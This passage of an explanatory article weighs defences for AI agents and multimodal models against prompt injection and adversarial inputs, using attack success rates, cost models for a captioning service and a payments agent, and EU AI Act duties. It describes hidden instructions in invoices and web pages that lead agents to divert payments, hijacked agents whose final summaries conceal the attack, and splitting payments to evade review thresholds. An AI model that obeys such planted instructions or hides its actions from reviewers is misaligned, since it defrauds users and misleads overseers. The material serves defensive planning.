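Some testing can also wait until after release. When Anthropic published the Opus 5 card, it was still setting up the bounty in which outsiders would attack that model directly. Waiting gets the product to customers sooner but leaves them exposed to any flaws the bounty later finds.

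### Limiting the damage

The operator can also reduce the harm a successful attack does. The table compares five ways to do this.

| Choice | Main cost | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the image or audio channel closed | The whole value of the feature | Attacks through text |
| Lower the resolution | Lost detail, especially small print | Most perturbations and any large text |
| Restrict actions after the model reads untrusted media | Some tasks need an extra step | Wrong answers and misuse of permitted actions |
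| Require human approval | About 17 cents per 30-second review | Reviewers' mistakes |
| Stage access | Vetting, and a more limited service for others | Misuse by approved users, and attacks on them by outsiders |

Closing a channel can be partial. A bank could accept spoken questions about a balance but require customers to type payment instructions.

Lowering the resolution saves tokens but still leaves attackers with a large advantage. Shrinking a picture from 1,024 by 1,024 pixels to 224 by 224 removes 95 per cent of the numbers an attacker can change, but in the linear model discussed earlier, the attacker's advantage over random noise falls only from about 1,770 to 388. The CLIP encoders in the transfer attacks work at about the lower size, and perturbations fool them easily.

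The evidence for restricting actions is better. Some of Anthropic's products offer "auto mode", which combines probes that look for injected instructions in incoming data with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. In 129 browser scenarios, with ten attempts in each, it reduced the success rate of attacks on Opus 5 from 3.70 per cent to zero, and on the older Opus 4.8 from 31.5 to 0.08 per cent. By the 3/n rule, up to 2.3 per cent of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable on Opus 5. In the separate computer-use test, probes alone did not reduce the number of vulnerable Opus 5 scenarios, which stayed at one of 14.

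An operator has to measure how well such safeguards work, because a plausible one may do very little. In Anthropic's tests of its Chrome extension, the original safeguards reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4 per cent.

Human approval works only if the reviewer sees the action itself. In the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, 8,648 attacks succeeded, and most of these had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer. A reviewer who relies on the agent's summary could therefore approve a fraudulent payment. The approval screen should show the recipient and amount, taken directly from the payment system.

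Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models are a documented case of staged access. Both use the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while Mythos is available to vetted organisations. According to the system card for version 5.1, Anthropic can also pass a blocked request to the older Opus 4.8 instead of refusing it, so honest users still get an answer, though of somewhat lower quality.

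That arrangement has a drawback, since Opus 4.8 was far easier to hijack than Opus 5 in the tests above. If a request includes a stranger's web page, passing it to an older model could reduce one risk but increase the risk of hijacking. Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 as its fallback also scored slightly worse on some measures of alignment, but Anthropic judged the combination safer overall because the older model is less capable.

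### A captioning service and a payments agent

A hypothetical service captions 10 million holiday photographs a month, 1,000 of which are hostile. An ordinary mistake costs one cent and a successful attack costs $1. If 60 per cent of the attacks succeed, they cost $600 a month. Light hardening would prevent about 180 of the successful attacks, saving $180, but would add $8,000 in ordinary mistakes. Hostile photographs make up 0.01 per cent of the total, far below the 0.44 per cent at which hardening becomes worthwhile.

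This operator should leave the encoder as it is, cap the length of answers and spend perhaps $2,000 per release on testing, mostly for two days of expert labour. The decision would change if customers used the captions to identify medicines. If each successful attack did $10,000 of harm, preventing 180 attacks a month would save $1.8 million a month.

Suppose an agent reads 100,000 invoices and web pages a month and makes 10,000 payments. Suppose also that 100 of the documents contain hidden instructions and that each successful attack diverts $5,000. The table uses the measured success rates as rough guides, although none was measured on this task.

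| Success rate | Expected monthly loss |
|---|---|
| 0.2% (Opus 5, one attempt) | $1,000 |
| 3.1% (GPT-5.6 Sol, one attempt) | $15,500 |
| 20% (GPT-5.6 Sol, within 15 attempts) | $100,000 |

Reviewing every payment for 30 seconds costs about $1,670 a month. If reviewers catch 90 per cent of the frauds, this saves $13,950 at an attack success rate of 3.1 per cent but only $900 at 0.2 per cent. If 5 per cent of payments go to new recipients, reviewing only those costs $83 a month and still covers most attempts to divert money to an attacker's account.

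If only payments above $1,000 need approval, an attacker can evade review by requesting several payments of $999. Limiting the total that the agent can pay without approval to, for example, $10,000 a day would cap daily losses from unapproved payments at that amount, whatever the attackers' success rate. Testing can't guarantee such a cap against an attacker who adapts.

Before release, this operator could reasonably spend $14,400 on 30,000 attempts to make the agent pay a new recipient, and $20,000 on 20 days of expert work. The total, $34,400, is 17 times the captioning service's budget, although the agent handles a hundredth as many inputs.

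### What EU law requires

Operators of some systems will not be free to decide on cost alone. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, their providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for several kinds of attack, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make a mistake.

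The article requires solutions that suit the circumstances and risks, but sets no maximum success rate for attacks and prescribes no particular defence. A provider could probably justify choosing limits on actions over adversarial training if it had documented its reasons and test results. It would find it much harder to justify never having considered adversarial examples.

The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed these duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as software that screens job applicants. For AI in products already subject to EU safety law, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The tasks described here would not by themselves make the captioning service or the payments agent high-risk.
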